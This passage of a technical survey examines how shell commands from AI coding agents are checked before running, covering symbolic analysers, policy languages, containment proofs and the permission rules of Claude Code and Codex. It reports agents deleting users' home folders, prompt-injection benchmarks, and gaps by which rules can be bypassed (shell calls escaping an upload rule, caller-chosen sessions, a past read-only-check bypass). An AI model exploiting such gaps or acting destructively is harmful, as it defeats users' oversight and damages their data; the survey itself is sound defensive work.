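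The following made-up script shows how SaSh combines these pieces:

```
cd build || echo "no build folder"
rm -r ./*
```

The operator `||` runs the second command only if the first fails, so SaSh makes a copy of its state for each possible result of `cd`. Suppose the script starts in `/home/ana/project`, and the policy permits deletion only inside `build`.

| | `cd` succeeds | `cd` fails |
|---|---|---|
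| Current folder | `/home/ana/project/build` | `/home/ana/project` |
| What `rm -r ./*` would delete | build files | the project's files |
| Policy | permits | forbids |

The path condition, P, is the list of facts that must be true for a run to take a particular path. SaSh also generates an assertion, A, which might state that a command doesn't delete an important folder. SaSh then uses a constraint solver, a program that searches for values that make a set of formulas true, to check whether P and A can both be true. If they can't, SaSh issues a warning.

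A sound checker would instead have to deny a command if P can be true while A is false. For example, suppose the value of `$1` in `rm -r "$1"` is unknown. It might be `build/old`, so P and A can be true together and SaSh does not warn. But it might also be `/`, so a sound checker must deny the command.

Lazarek and colleagues chose the looser test because, they argue, considering every dangerous value would produce a warning about the vast majority of practical `rm` commands. They want to find errors that occur even in favourable conditions, because developers ignore tools that warn about everything. A checker for agents examines a command just before it runs on a particular machine, so it can often look up the value of `$1` and the state of the disk instead of considering every possibility. Shseer already has a mode that starts from the current machine's state.

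### How SaSh limits the number of paths

Almost any command can fail, and some can fail in several ways. `rm a b c` might delete any subset of its three files, which gives eight possible outcomes. A second command of the same kind would raise the total to 64. SaSh therefore models a command as either succeeding or failing as a whole. It models failure only if the script explicitly depends on the result, for example through `if`, `&&` or `||`, and otherwise treats the command as successful.

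This assumption matters for accidents like Gupta's. SaSh analysed a script from a computing cluster that used `xargs` to move many files to the same destination. It treated `xargs` as three `mv` commands in a row and found that the second might overwrite the result of the first. It correctly warned that the script would lose data unless the destination was already a folder. But if the script had first run `mkdir archive` without handling a possible failure, SaSh would have assumed that the folder now existed, and the moves would have seemed safe.

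Even with fewer outcomes to consider, a long script can have too many paths to explore, so SaSh begins with a quick search for dangerous ones. At each branch, it counts the commands on each side that can have destructive effects and follows the side with more of them. This search can take up to a third of the time limit. SaSh then explores the script more fully and runs the solver. In one Debian installation script, a 20-way branch inside a loop separated the original error from the dangerous `rm`. SaSh found the error in less than 30 seconds with the quick search, but had not found it after an hour without it.

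SaSh makes other simplifications that limit what users can conclude from a lack of warnings. It normally follows a loop for only three iterations, treats background commands as if they ran one after another, and ignores signal-handling instructions. It doesn't model file permissions, so `sudo rm` has the same specification as `rm`. It also assumes that an unknown variable stands for a file name, not an option.

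SaSh's map of paths does not directly represent one folder being inside another. The 2025 paper by Lazarek and colleagues gives the example of a script that deletes a folder and then tries to read the file `config` inside it. To catch this error, a checker must account for the fact that deleting a folder also deletes its contents. Shseer represents folder nesting directly, using a graph of folders and files in which different paths can lead to the same file or folder. SaSh's simpler map makes the solver's work easier but loses this information.

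The same 2025 paper proposed an analysis that would provide guarantees about all possible executions. SaSh is a tool for finding bugs and doesn't provide those guarantees, so a checker that allowed every command in which SaSh found no bugs would be unsound.

### What SaSh found

Lazarek and colleagues tested SaSh on 61 scripts with 116 documented bugs, from sources such as programming forums and public code repositories. They also ran it on the corrected version of each script to see whether it still reported the bug. For comparison, they ran ShellCheck, the pattern-based tool, and counted any related warning as a success.

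| | SaSh | ShellCheck |
|---|---|---|
| Documented bugs found, out of 116 | 115 | 42 |
| Bugs found but still reported after the fix | 0 | 7 |
| Bugs found in rewritten scripts, out of 42 | 42 | 0 |

The rewritten scripts behaved like the originals but were worded differently. The researchers chose only bugs that ShellCheck had found in the originals, so the test was bound to be harder on ShellCheck than a random selection would have been. The test still shows how much ShellCheck depends on a script's wording, whereas SaSh's results did not change.

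The one bug SaSh missed depended on the user's intention. A Debian script had an option for printing a list of packages, but it also deleted the folder the user had named. Deleting a folder named by the user is often what a script should do, so SaSh had no general rule against it.

A detection rate of 99% is probably too optimistic for new kinds of error, because SaSh's eight bug categories came from a review of these same scripts. Two scripts account for 30 of the 116 bugs, so the count of scripts (60 of 61) is a better guide than the count of bugs.

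The zero for false alarms means that SaSh stopped reporting each bug once the bug was gone. It is narrower than the false-positive rate defined earlier because it does not count unrelated warnings about the corrected scripts. The researchers also ran SaSh on 119 scripts they considered correct, but only to measure its speed. It is therefore still unknown how many harmless commands SaSh would block if someone used it as a checker.

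SaSh's results on previously unexamined code are more independent. It found 70 new bugs in 44 open-source projects, including the machine-learning library PyTorch. The researchers confirmed each bug by hand, and the projects had accepted 27 fixes by the time of writing. The bugs range from clean-up commands that could delete the wrong folder to error checks that never take effect. These figures show that SaSh finds real bugs, but they don't measure what share of the bugs in those projects it found.

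Six of the 61 test scripts contain commands attributed to Claude, Anthropic's model. They include two that deleted a user's home folder and one that deleted the only copy of a file. Each script is at most four lines long, and SaSh found all eight documented bugs in them, taking at most 0.12 seconds per script. These six cases were chosen because something had gone wrong, so they cannot be used to estimate a detection rate for agents in general, but they suggest that SaSh is fast enough for short commands.

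Longer scripts take more time. Of the 119 correct scripts, SaSh finished analysing 77 within a second and 110 within a minute, but three were still unfinished after an hour. It can report bugs before it finishes, and it found the Steam bug in the full 450-line script in 4.8 seconds. An agent's checker needs a rule for when time runs out. An incomplete search is still useful for finding bugs, but a sound checker should treat an unexplored path as a reason to deny the command or ask.

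Accidental deletion of a home folder is still a problem. Willison (2026) quotes a July 2026 statement by Thibault Sottiaux about reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files in Codex. This happened most often when users had given Codex full access without a sandbox. The model would try to set `HOME`, the variable that normally holds the path of the user's home folder, to a temporary folder, and then delete the real home folder by mistake. `rm -rf "$HOME"` is routine if the variable holds a temporary path and disastrous otherwise, so a checker has to track the variable's value.

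### Checking the text that passes between commands

Many shell commands act on the output of other commands. A pipeline, written with `|`, sends one program's output to the next as text, and the receiving program may treat that text as a list of files to delete. Li's system, RT, checks whether each program's output is suitable for the program that receives it.

RT gives each command a regular type, which uses regular expressions to describe the lines that a command accepts and the lines that it produces. In a regular expression, `.` stands for any character, `*` means any number of repetitions, `+` means at least one, and `[0-9]` stands for any digit. The following pipeline, adapted from Li, is supposed to find files with names such as `book1.txt` and print their contents:

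```
find . | grep -E 'book[0-9]+\.txt' | xargs cat
```

| Command | Lines it accepts | Lines it produces |
|---|---|---|
| `find .` | none | `\.(/.+)?` |
| `grep` | `.*` | `.*book[0-9]+\.txt.*` |
| `xargs cat` | text without spaces or tabs, or quoted text | `.*` |

`find .` lists the current folder and every path below it, so each line is either `.` or starts with `./`. `grep` keeps the lines that match its pattern. `xargs cat` turns those lines into arguments for `cat`, but it splits them at unquoted spaces.

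RT first computes which lines can reach `xargs` by combining what `find` can produce with what `grep` lets through. It then checks whether `xargs cat` accepts all of these lines, which an algorithm can always determine for regular expressions of this kind. Here it doesn't accept them all, and RT produces a counterexample in which a file name contains a space. A file called `my book1.txt` would reach `cat` as two names, `./my` and `book1.txt`. If the last command were `xargs rm`, the same mistake could delete an unrelated file called `book1.txt`.

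Li's suggested correction is a stricter pattern that accepts only lines such as `./book1.txt`. This removes the error but also leaves out books in subfolders, which the original program was supposed to include. RT can show that the commands in the corrected pipeline are compatible without showing that the pipeline does what the user wanted.

Some commands need more flexible types. `sort -n`, which sorts lines by number, reorders the lines it receives without changing them. RT's type for it uses a variable, α, for the set of incoming lines. Under this type, if every line in α begins with a number, the output lines also belong to α. Anything else RT has inferred about the incoming lines therefore still holds for the output lines.

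Li tested RT on 954 programs, of which 224 contained errors. RT detected 158 of the faulty programs (71%) and wrongly reported errors in 33 of the 730 correct ones (about 4.5%). The overall accuracy of 90% is less informative because most of the programs were correct. More than half of the faulty programs came from a language model that Li had prompted to make common mistakes, so the detection rate might be different for errors made by people.

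Most of the missed errors, 47 out of 66, occurred because RT had no information about the expected format of the final output. When developers added notes about their expectations, the number of misses fell to 19. The remaining errors involved properties that RT's types cannot express, such as whether the lines are in order. RT took 0.02 seconds per program on average, and always less than a second, so a checker could run it before each pipeline. But RT describes text, not changes to files, so it would have to work alongside specifications like the one for `mv`.

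### The cost of coverage

Each of these systems depends on a library of command descriptions that somebody has to write. The systems differ in what they assume about a command that isn't in the library.

| System | What it describes | Commands covered | Assumption about other commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shseer | changes to the file tree | 6 | no side effects, or optionally any effect |
| SaSh | file states, output and success or failure | a small hand-written library | no effect |
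| RT | lines of text going in and out | 71 of 106 GNU core utilities | accepts and produces any text |

RT covers about two thirds of the GNU core utilities, the standard set of basic programs on most Linux systems, and 86% of the command uses in Li's sample from GitHub. This can still leave many pipelines only partly covered. If the gaps were spread at random, a pipeline of four commands would have only about a 55% chance of being fully covered. Developers' own programs and scripts are a further gap, because no general library can include them.

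A bug finder can avoid many warnings by assuming that an unknown command does nothing, but a safety checker that assumed this would allow a program because nobody had described it. Shseer's optional setting is closer to what a sound checker needs, because it over-approximates the command's effects and discards everything the analysis had established about the files. Narsipur explains that this setting is not the default because most real scripts contain custom commands, and the cautious assumption can make the analysis less useful than an unsound one.

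Covering a command also means covering its options. A command with k independent on/off options has 2^k combinations of them. Testing `rm` with and without `-r` and `-f` takes four combinations, and trying each on a file, a folder and a missing path makes 12 tests. A command with five such options and two paths, each in any of those three states, would need 32 × 9 = 288 tests, before considering links, permissions or several files at once. A person can write fewer rules because many options do not affect the result. SaSh reduces six options of `rm` to two kinds of behaviour.

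Such shortcuts can introduce errors. SaSh's published specification gives `rm -f` the same requirements as plain `rm`, including that the file must exist, but `rm -f` succeeds even if the file is missing. SaSh would therefore warn that the second command in `rm a.txt; rm -f a.txt` is certain to fail, although it would work. This mistake would only cause a false alarm, but if a specification left out a deletion, a checker could allow a forbidden command.

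In 2025 Lazarek and colleagues proposed a way to reduce both the work of writing specifications and the risk of such errors. A language model would read a command's manual and list the options and arguments it accepts, in a format that permits only legitimate combinations. Software would then run the command in many small test environments and derive the specification from the resulting changes. The proposed tests for `rm` included a missing path, so they should reveal how `-f` behaves. SaSh still uses specifications that experts wrote by hand, and its developers leave automatic generation and public contributions to future work.

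Observed tests would still cover only the situations somebody thought to create. They would also need repeating for different systems and versions, because programs with the same name can differ in their options or behaviour. A specification tested on Linux might be wrong for the macOS version of the command, so a checker has to confirm which program the shell will start before relying on a description of its behaviour.

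## Writing a safety policy that a machine can check

Even after a checker has established that `rm -r build/old` will delete a folder, it needs a policy to decide whether an agent may run the command. The policy must be precise enough for a program to apply as written. "Don't leak secrets" is too vague, but a program can apply "No network traffic after reading a secret file" once someone has listed the secret files and defined network traffic.

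Formally, a policy is a set of permitted traces. The example policy includes the trace "download a library, read `secrets.env`" but not the trace "read `secrets.env`, download a library". A program satisfies the policy if every trace it can produce is in the set.

### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out which policies a monitor can enforce if it watches a single execution and can only stop it. Such a monitor doesn't know what the program will do next, or what it would have done with different input. A policy that it can enforce must therefore meet three conditions:

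- The policy judges each trace by itself, without comparing it with other traces.
- If a trace is forbidden, so is every longer trace that begins with it. The program might end at any moment, so the monitor can't let a violation pass in the hope that a later action will repair it.
- If a trace t is forbidden, then for some number i, the first i actions of t already form a forbidden trace. Otherwise the monitor might wait forever without reaching a verdict.

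A policy that meets these conditions is a safety property, meaning that any violation can be detected from a finite prefix (beginning) of the trace. "Never delete `src`" is a safety property because deleting `src` violates it immediately. Schneider proved that a monitor of this kind can enforce only safety properties.

Schneider describes safety properties with security automata. An automaton has a set of states and moves between them as it reads the program's actions. If it has no move for the next action, the monitor stops the program before that action takes effect. The policy on secret files needs two states, and the automaton starts in CLEAN:

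```
            reads a secret file
  CLEAN  ------------------------>  EXPOSED

  In CLEAN:    any other action leaves the state unchanged
  In EXPOSED:  network traffic has no move, so the program stops
               any other action leaves the state unchanged
```

| Step | Permitted trace | State afterwards | Forbidden trace | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | download a library | CLEAN | read `secrets.env` | EXPOSED |
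| 2 | read `secrets.env` | EXPOSED | run the tests | EXPOSED |
| 3 | run the tests | EXPOSED | download a library | no move: stop |

Both traces contain the same three actions, so a fixed rule that checks one action at a time must permit both downloads or neither. The automaton can distinguish the traces because it records whether the program has read a secret. The second download may well be harmless, but the policy forbids it because any network request could carry the secret.

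### Liveness and hyperproperties

Some reasonable policies are liveness properties, which require something to happen eventually, rather than safety properties. One example is the rule "if the agent stops the web server, it must eventually start it again". No finite trace proves that the agent has broken this rule, because the agent could still restart the server with its next action.

Adding a deadline turns this rule into a safety property, but whether the monitor can enforce it depends on the kind of deadline. If the agent must restart the server within ten actions, the monitor can stop the agent before it runs out of actions. That satisfies the policy, although the server stays down. If the deadline is sixty seconds, stopping the agent doesn't help, because time keeps passing. Schneider uses a similar case to show that this kind of monitor can't enforce all safety properties. A monitor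 that could insert actions might restart the server itself, but the theorem doesn't cover monitors of that kind.

A single trace may not show whether a program has broken a rule about what information it can reveal. Suppose an agent reads a salary file and then writes a report containing the number 3. The trace doesn't show whether the 3 depends on the salaries. To find out, a checker has to compare executions, for example by changing the salaries and seeing whether the report changes too. Clarkson and Schneider (2010) called conditions on whole sets of traces hyperproperties. Formally, a hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces, while an ordinary property is a set of traces.

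Stopping some executions can even create a leak. Suppose the number in the report could take any value regardless of the salaries, so the report reveals nothing about them. If a monitor stopped every run except those in which the number equals the highest salary, the report would reveal that salary.

Schneider notes that monitors meant to control information flow actually enforce a stricter safety property. For example, a monitor might forbid any report from leaving the machine after the agent has read the salaries, which also blocks harmless reports. Tether's security labels, which are secrecy marks that follow data when a program copies it, rely on the same kind of over-approximation.

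### Five policy languages

An automaton with many states is hard to draw and harder to read, so people usually write policies in a language designed for the purpose.

Cedar, from Amazon's cloud division AWS, evaluates one request at a time. A request names who is acting, the action and the resource, and can carry details such as a tool's arguments. Cedar refuses a request unless a `permit` rule matches it, and a matching `forbid` rule overrides any `permit`, regardless of the order of the rules. AWS applies Cedar policies to every agent tool call that passes through its gateway. Cedar's developers have a formal specification in Lean and, as Sistla and colleagues mention, test the working implementation against it. Cedar keeps no history, so the same request always gets the same answer under the same policy. That makes decisions easier to audit, but Cedar cannot express the rule about secret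 files.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a language whose rules allow or forbid a tool call based on the tool's name and arguments. Conditions can use comparisons, lists and regular expressions. Progent checks `forbid` rules first and blocks any call that no rule matches. After blocking a call, it can end the run, ask the user, or return an error message so the agent can try something else.

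A language model writes Progent's first policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. In one example, a user asks the agent to carry out the tasks listed in an email. At first the policy only lets the agent search for that email. The email contains a request for a summary on Slack, a messaging service, so the model proposes adding the tools for reading mail and posting messages. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, `alice`, the policy allows messages only to `alice`.

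*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) divides each rule into a trigger, a check and an enforcement. In its main example, a money transfer triggers the rule, the check tests whether the recipient is outside the family, and the enforcement is to ask the user. A rule can also stop the agent, carry out a predefined action or have the model re-examine its plan. For code, *AgentSpec* mentions a check called `is_destructive_cmd`, which tests for commands such as `rm`. Such a rule's quality depends on how well someone has written that test.

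Dogwood extends Cedar with conditions on what the agent did earlier. A rule can depend on whether an event occurred within a period, how often it occurred, how many different values it involved, or a running total. Every valid Cedar policy is also a valid Dogwood policy. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) reports that AWS released Dogwood in August 2026.

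NVIDIA's *OpenShell* describes a system that runs each agent in a sandbox with rules about files and network access. The kernel applies the file rules even to programs that the agent writes and starts. A supervisor outside the agent's workload checks network requests, and for some kinds of traffic it can let the agent read from a service but not write to it. According to NVIDIA's *Policy Schema Reference*, some sections of a policy are fixed once the sandbox exists, but an operator can change others during a run.

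| Language | What a rule can refer to | Memory of earlier actions | What it receives for `rm -r build/old` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | actor, action, resource, request details | none | a shell-tool request containing the line as text |
| Progent | tool name and arguments | none, though the policy can change between calls | a shell-tool call containing the line as text |
| AgentSpec | events and custom checks | whatever the checks look up | an event, with the line as text |
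| Dogwood | the same as Cedar, plus earlier events | one session | a shell-tool request containing the line as text |
| OpenShell | files, network destinations, processes | none | the file operations that `rm` attempts |

### One rule in two languages

Suppose an agent has one tool for reading secret files, `read_secret`, and one for sending files to a server, `upload`. This Dogwood rule forbids an upload after a secret read. It adapts a pattern from AWS's *Authoring temporal policies*:

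```
forbid (
    principal,
    action == AgentCore::Action::"Files___upload",
    resource
)
when temporal {
    formerly within 24h
    AgentCore::Action::"Files___read_secret"::request{
        eventResource: resource
    }
};
```

Both tools also need ordinary `permit` rules, because Dogwood denies by default. A similar rule in AgentSpec would be:

```
rule @no_upload_after_secret
trigger upload
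check
    secret_was_read
enforce
    stop
end
```

The AgentSpec version is shorter because it relies on `secret_was_read`, a custom check that would have to do the difficult part, searching the agent's earlier steps. The rule is only as reliable as that check. In Dogwood, the search is part of the rule, so a reader can see exactly which earlier events count.

The Dogwood rule is still weaker than the automaton, which stays in EXPOSED for the rest of the run. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, each condition covers only events from the past 24 hours within one session. The software that calls the gateway chooses the session's identifier, and a new session starts with an empty history. AWS therefore advises against treating a per-session call limit as a hard control on a caller that chooses the identifier. The rule about secrets has the same weakness unless the harness, rather than the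 agent, assigns sessions.

The word `request` also matters because agents can make several calls at once. Dogwood records a request event when the policy authorises a call, and a response event when the tool finishes successfully. If the rule matched `response`, it would permit an upload that began while a secret read was still in progress. InfoQ describes the same problem in a policy that caps money transfers at $5,000. If three transfers of $2,000 arrive before any has finished, a rule that adds up responses gets a total of zero and allows all three, while one that adds up requests denies the third.

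Cedar's automated analysis tools do not work on conditions about history, which Dogwood supports, so AWS made Dogwood a separate language. InfoQ also reports that AWS intends Dogwood's reference interpreter for testing the language, not for production use. AWS plans to add properties about what must eventually happen, but by Schneider's theorem, a monitor that can only stop the agent cannot enforce them.

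### Proving that a revision permits nothing new

A policy revision can accidentally permit something that the old version blocked. For rules about single calls, a constraint solver can verify that this hasn't happened.

Let A(P) be the set of calls that policy P permits. A revised policy P′ permits nothing new if A(P′) ⊆ A(P), a relation called policy containment. Progent tests for containment by turning each policy into a formula that is true of a call if at least one `allow` rule matches it and no `forbid` rule does. For each tool, a solver then searches for arguments that satisfy the formula for P′ but not the formula for P. Any such arguments are a counterexample to containment, and if the solver proves that none exist, containment holds for every possible argument to that tool.

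Consider a made-up policy with three rules:

1. Allow `delete(path)` if the path starts with `build/`.
2. Forbid `delete(path)` if the path ends with `.db`, the usual ending for a database.
3. Allow `upload(file, host)` if the host is `ci.example`.

| Revision | What the solver looks for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A: rule 1 covers only `build/tmp/` | a path in `build/tmp/` that doesn't end with `.db` and that the old policy refuses | none exists, so A permits nothing new |
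| B: the same change, and rule 2 is gone | a path in `build/tmp/` that the old policy refuses | `build/tmp/users.db` |

Whoever wrote revision B may have assumed that nobody keeps databases in a temporary folder. The revision covers a smaller folder, which makes it look stricter, and it removes many permissions. But it also adds one, so it is an expansion under Progent's formal definition, which counts any update that permits even one new call.

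Progent applies an update automatically if it permits nothing new, and requires approval for an expansion. Between approvals, the set of permitted calls can therefore only stay the same or shrink:

A(P₀) ⊇ A(P₁) ⊇ A(P₂) ⊇ …

Shi and colleagues call this monotonic confinement. It holds even if a prompt injection has manipulated the model that proposes the updates. It does not protect against a person who approves a bad expansion, or against an initial policy that was already too permissive.

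Progent also lets an organisation set permanent rules that take priority over the policy for a particular task. Under the procedure Shi and colleagues describe, the task's policy cannot permit a call that a permanent rule forbids, but it may permit a call that no permanent rule matches. Their claim that the combined policy permits no more than the permanent rules do is therefore too strong by their own definitions.

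OpenShell includes a policy prover that compares an agent's permissions with a boundary set by the operator. It either proves that the permissions stay inside the boundary or gives a concrete action that goes beyond it. A reviewer can judge such an action more easily than a long list of changed rules.

Containment is a stronger requirement when a policy has memory. Sistla and colleagues call one Tether policy no more permissive than another only if, in every security state the monitor might be in, the second permits everything the first permits. For the rule on secrets, this means checking both the CLEAN and EXPOSED states.

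### What the proof leaves open

A containment proof compares one set of rules with another, but it does not prove that a command does what its request names. With a tool like `delete(path)`, the name and argument describe the effect fairly completely if the tool's code is correct. With a shell tool, the request might contain only the name `shell` and the text `make clean`, which doesn't name any files to delete.

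The same gap affects the Dogwood rule about secrets. If the agent also has a shell tool and uses it to run a test script that contacts a server, there is no `upload` call and the rule does not apply. The policy would still pass any analysis of its wording. Schneider similarly warns, in discussing automata, that a rule against sending messages works only if its definition of sending covers every way a program can send one, some of which may be buried deep in the system.

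One remedy is to give the agent a more limited language. AWS's *Introducing Trusted Remote Execution* presents Rex, which runs scripts in a small language called Rhai. Rhai has no built-in access to the system, so a script can use only the operations that Rex supplies. Rex checks each operation against a Cedar policy when the script calls it, and the action named in the policy is the one that Rex performs. The drawback is that an agent cannot run existing bash scripts as they are.

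OpenShell leaves the agent's programs unchanged and enforces its rules on the files and connections they request. This closes much of the gap for rules about paths and hosts. However, Sistla and colleagues classify OpenShell's rules, like Cedar's, as stateless, which means the rules cannot express "no network traffic after reading a secret file".

### How Progent and AgentSpec performed

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent handles banking, Slack, travel or office tasks while text returned by its tools contains planted instructions. GPT-4o ran the agent and wrote the policies. The only handwritten rules allowed harmless tools that read information.

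| Setup on AgentDojo | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| First policy only, no updates | 2.5% |
| Updates, with every expansion approved automatically | 1.0% |
| A person reviews the first policy and every expansion | 0% |

The agent completed about as many of its legitimate tasks with Progent as without it. The main result, 1.0%, comes from the setup that approved every expansion, which the researchers chose to represent a careless user. The solver's verdict never blocked anything in that setup, so the result mainly measures how well GPT-4o writes policies. The containment check is useful because it limits human review to expansions, which made up only 6% of updates.

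Without handwritten rules, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9% on a second benchmark, ASB, which has ten scenarios and five attack templates. Most of the remaining successful attacks used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools for the task. Handwritten rules based on knowledge of which tools to trust reduced the rate to zero.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) argues that handwritten policies are still prone to error, and that Progent's automatic updates depend on a language model correctly ignoring malicious instructions. The second objection is strongest when the system approves every expansion of the agent's permissions. If the system denies every expansion, a fooled model cannot add permissions, but the agent may be unable to finish some legitimate tasks.

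The AgentDojo results provide little evidence about shell commands, because the tools took structured calls. A call to `send_email` has a separate recipient field that a rule can inspect directly. Shi and colleagues also connected Progent to OpenHands, a coding agent, but tested it on a converted version of the AgentDojo tasks. They used a proxy between the agent and its external tools. They acknowledge that the proxy cannot protect tools built into the agent, and a coding agent's shell is often built in.

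The AgentSpec evaluation included input closer to free text. Wang and colleagues report that AgentSpec prevented over 90% of unsafe executions on RedCode-Exec, a set of prompts covering 25 types of vulnerability in code execution. AgentSpec's rules for code apply to a Python interpreter that receives whole programs, so they have to detect danger in program text. In the more structured tests, AgentSpec stopped every hazardous action in ten categories of household-robot task, where actions have names such as `pick` and `pour`, and every violation in the tested driving scenarios. Evaluating the rules took milliseconds.

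Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 model write the rules. About 96% of the robot actions that its rules flagged were hazardous, but the rules caught only 71% of the hazards. Its rules for code caught 87% of the risky cases.

These scores depend on the particular rules as much as on the language. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) used AgentSpec as a baseline for judging recorded agent runs, with three default rules that covered destructive deletion, sending data out by web request, and access to system files. The paper studied other kinds of failure, such as an agent rewriting its goal or doing plausible extra work that nobody had requested. An agent can do either without triggering any of the three rules.

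## Checkers that read a command before it runs

Most policy languages for agents receive a shell command as text, so a rule is only as reliable as the software that interprets that text. The simplest checkers compare the text with a list. More elaborate ones split a line into separate commands, parse it into a syntax tree, or combine several kinds of evidence into a score. All of these checks are static and most finish within a few milliseconds, but none proves that a command is safe.

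### Lists of strings

If a command is missing from a checker's list, a list of forbidden strings lets it through even when it is harmful, and a list of permitted strings blocks it even when it is harmless.

As a baseline for CARE, Liu and colleagues tested 549 commands against a list of 22 forbidden patterns that describe the most serious ways of destroying or leaking data. The list blocked none of the 329 harmless commands, but it caught only 38 of the 220 dangerous ones (17%).

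Coding agents therefore usually come with rules that permit familiar commands and ask about the rest.

### Prefix rules in Claude Code

A prefix rule matches any command that starts with the words it specifies. For example, `npm test` runs a JavaScript project's tests, and the Claude Code rule `Bash(npm test *)` matches that command followed by any arguments. The `*` stands for any text, including spaces.

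Anthropic documents three kinds of rule for Claude Code: deny, ask and allow. Claude Code checks them in that order and stops at the first match. If a user denies `aws *`, a rule allowing `aws s3 ls` has no effect, even though that command only lists stored files.

Small differences in a pattern can greatly change which commands it allows. `ls*` matches the unrelated program `lsof`, while `ls *` doesn't. `git log *` allows only commands that show a project's history, but `git * main` allows every git subcommand and every option before the subcommand, including one that makes git start another program. Claude Code warns the user at startup about allow rules like `git * main`.

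Claude Code splits a compound command at operators such as `&&`, `;` and `|`, and at line breaks. It runs the whole command without asking only if every part qualifies. A deny or ask rule applies if any part matches, even a part inside a loop or a command substitution. When a user permanently approves `git status && npm test`, Claude Code saves a rule for `npm test` alone, because `git status` already counts as read-only.

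Claude Code also removes certain wrappers, which are programs that start another command, before it looks for a match, so a rule for `npm test` also covers `timeout 30 npm test`, which stops the tests after 30 seconds. It does not remove other programs that start commands, such as `docker exec` and `npx`, so a rule such as `npx *` allows whatever command follows `npx`.

Allow and deny rules handle variables differently by design. In `NODE_ENV=test npm test`, the first word sets a variable for the program. An allow rule still matches only if the variable is on a short list of safe ones, whereas a deny rule matches whatever the variable is. A mistake is therefore more likely to cause an unnecessary question than to let an unwanted command run.

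Some commands need no rule at all. Claude Code recognises a fixed set as read-only, including `ls`, `cat`, `grep` and harmless forms of `git`, and normally runs them without asking. The exceptions follow from how the shell works:

- `sort` with an unquoted wildcard leads to a question, because a file's name might look like an option that makes `sort` write to disk. `ls *.ts` does not, because `ls` has no such option.
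- `cd` followed by `git` leads to a question if the folder changes, because git may run scripts that belong to the new folder.
- A redirection such as `ls > out.txt` leads to a separate check of `out.txt` against the rules for editing files.
- A command that Claude Code can't fully parse, or that is longer than 10,000 characters, always leads to a question.

Such a list of exceptions is hard to get right. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 vulnerability in which unusual spellings got past Claude Code's check for read-only commands. The vulnerability affected versions before 1.0.93, and exploiting it reliably required untrusted content in the agent's context.

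Anthropic warns that patterns for a command's arguments are fragile. A rule that allows `curl` for addresses starting with `http://github.com/` doesn't match the same address with `https`, or a command with an option before the address. Anthropic also says that a deny rule covers the form of a command that Claude usually writes and "isn't a security boundary around the program". For instance, a rule against reading a file covers `cat` but not a Python script that opens the file itself. For limits that don't depend on the command's text, Anthropic recommends the sandbox. A University of Vermont guide explains that the kernel enforces the sandbox on a command and everything it starts.

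### Prefix rules in Codex

Codex relies on its sandbox first and uses rules for the exceptions. By default, on a user's own machine, it turns off network access and limits writing to the project and temporary folders, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Commands that stay within those limits run automatically. The stricter `untrusted` setting runs only known read operations without asking.

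OpenAI's *Rules* explains how Codex users can let particular commands run outside the sandbox. A rule contains a list of words, such as `["gh", "pr", "view"]` for viewing a proposed change on GitHub, and one of three decisions: allow, prompt or forbidden. Codex compares the list with the command's words one by one, and if several rules match, it applies the strictest decision. The match has to be exact, so `gh pr --repo openai/codex view 7888` falls outside the rule even though it does the same kind of thing. Users can attach examples of commands that should and shouldn't match, and Codex tests them when it loads the rule.

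Codex splits a compound line only if it consists of plain words and the operators `&&`, `||`, `;` and `|`. If the line contains a redirection, a wildcard, a variable, a command substitution or a loop, Codex treats the whole line as one argument to bash and applies the rules to that single call.

An unsplit line no longer begins with the words a rule looks for. Rules that allow a command therefore don't match, which is cautious, but rules that forbid a program don't match either. The sandbox and the approval settings then have to block the program. Claude Code, by contrast, also searches for forbidden commands inside nested constructs. OpenAI labels its rules experimental.

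The table shows what happens to a rule for `npm test` in each system.

| Command | Claude Code, `Bash(npm test *)` | Codex, `["npm", "test"]` |
|---|---|---|
| `npm test` | matches | matches |
| `npm test && git push` | matches only the first part | matches only the first part |
| `timeout 30 npm test` | matches, after removing `timeout` | no match |
| `NODE_ENV=test npm test` | matches | no match, since Codex doesn't split the line |
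| `npm test > log.txt` | matches, with a separate check of `log.txt` | no match, since Codex doesn't split the line |
| `npm --silent test` | no match | no match |

All but one of these commands only run the tests, yet the two systems disagree on half of the table. The disagreement comes from how much of the shell's syntax each system interprets, not from how each assesses the danger.

OpenAI (2026) describes two rules that its engineers use. One allows `gh pr view` and `gh pr list`. The other allows `kubectl get`, `kubectl describe` and `kubectl logs`, which inspect programs running on a cluster of machines. These commands are useful for debugging and change nothing, but `kubectl get` can also display stored passwords if the agent's account has access to them. A rule that checks only the first two words cannot distinguish this use from others.

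### Rules on the syntax tree

A checker can apply rules to a command's syntax tree instead of its text. *safecmd*, a Python package for tools that run commands from language models, gets the tree from the bash parser shfmt. It then checks every command in the tree, including those inside pipelines and command substitutions, against a list of permitted commands. In `echo $(rm notes.txt)`, it would find both `echo` and `rm`, and reject the line because `rm` isn't on the default list.

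The list can also describe what particular options mean, which a plain prefix rule can't do. `find` searches for files, but `-delete` makes it delete them and `-exec` makes it run a command on each one. *safecmd* refuses `-delete`. For `-exec`, it extracts the inner command and checks that too, so `find . -exec ls {} \;` passes and the same line with `rm` fails. For `curl -o`, it takes the next word as the output file and checks it against a list of permitted destinations.

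By default, those destinations are the current folder, `/tmp` and `/dev/null`, a special file that discards whatever programs write to it. `ls > notes.txt` passes because `ls` is a permitted command and `notes.txt` is in the current folder. It passes even if `notes.txt` already exists and the shell will replace its contents, because the rules restrict where a command may write but don't check whether it overwrites existing data.

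The package's documentation recommends *safecmd* for guarding against accidental damage. It says the package does not protect against someone trying to get past the checks and offers no safety guarantees. Some commands on *safecmd*'s default list, such as those that install packages, change the machine.

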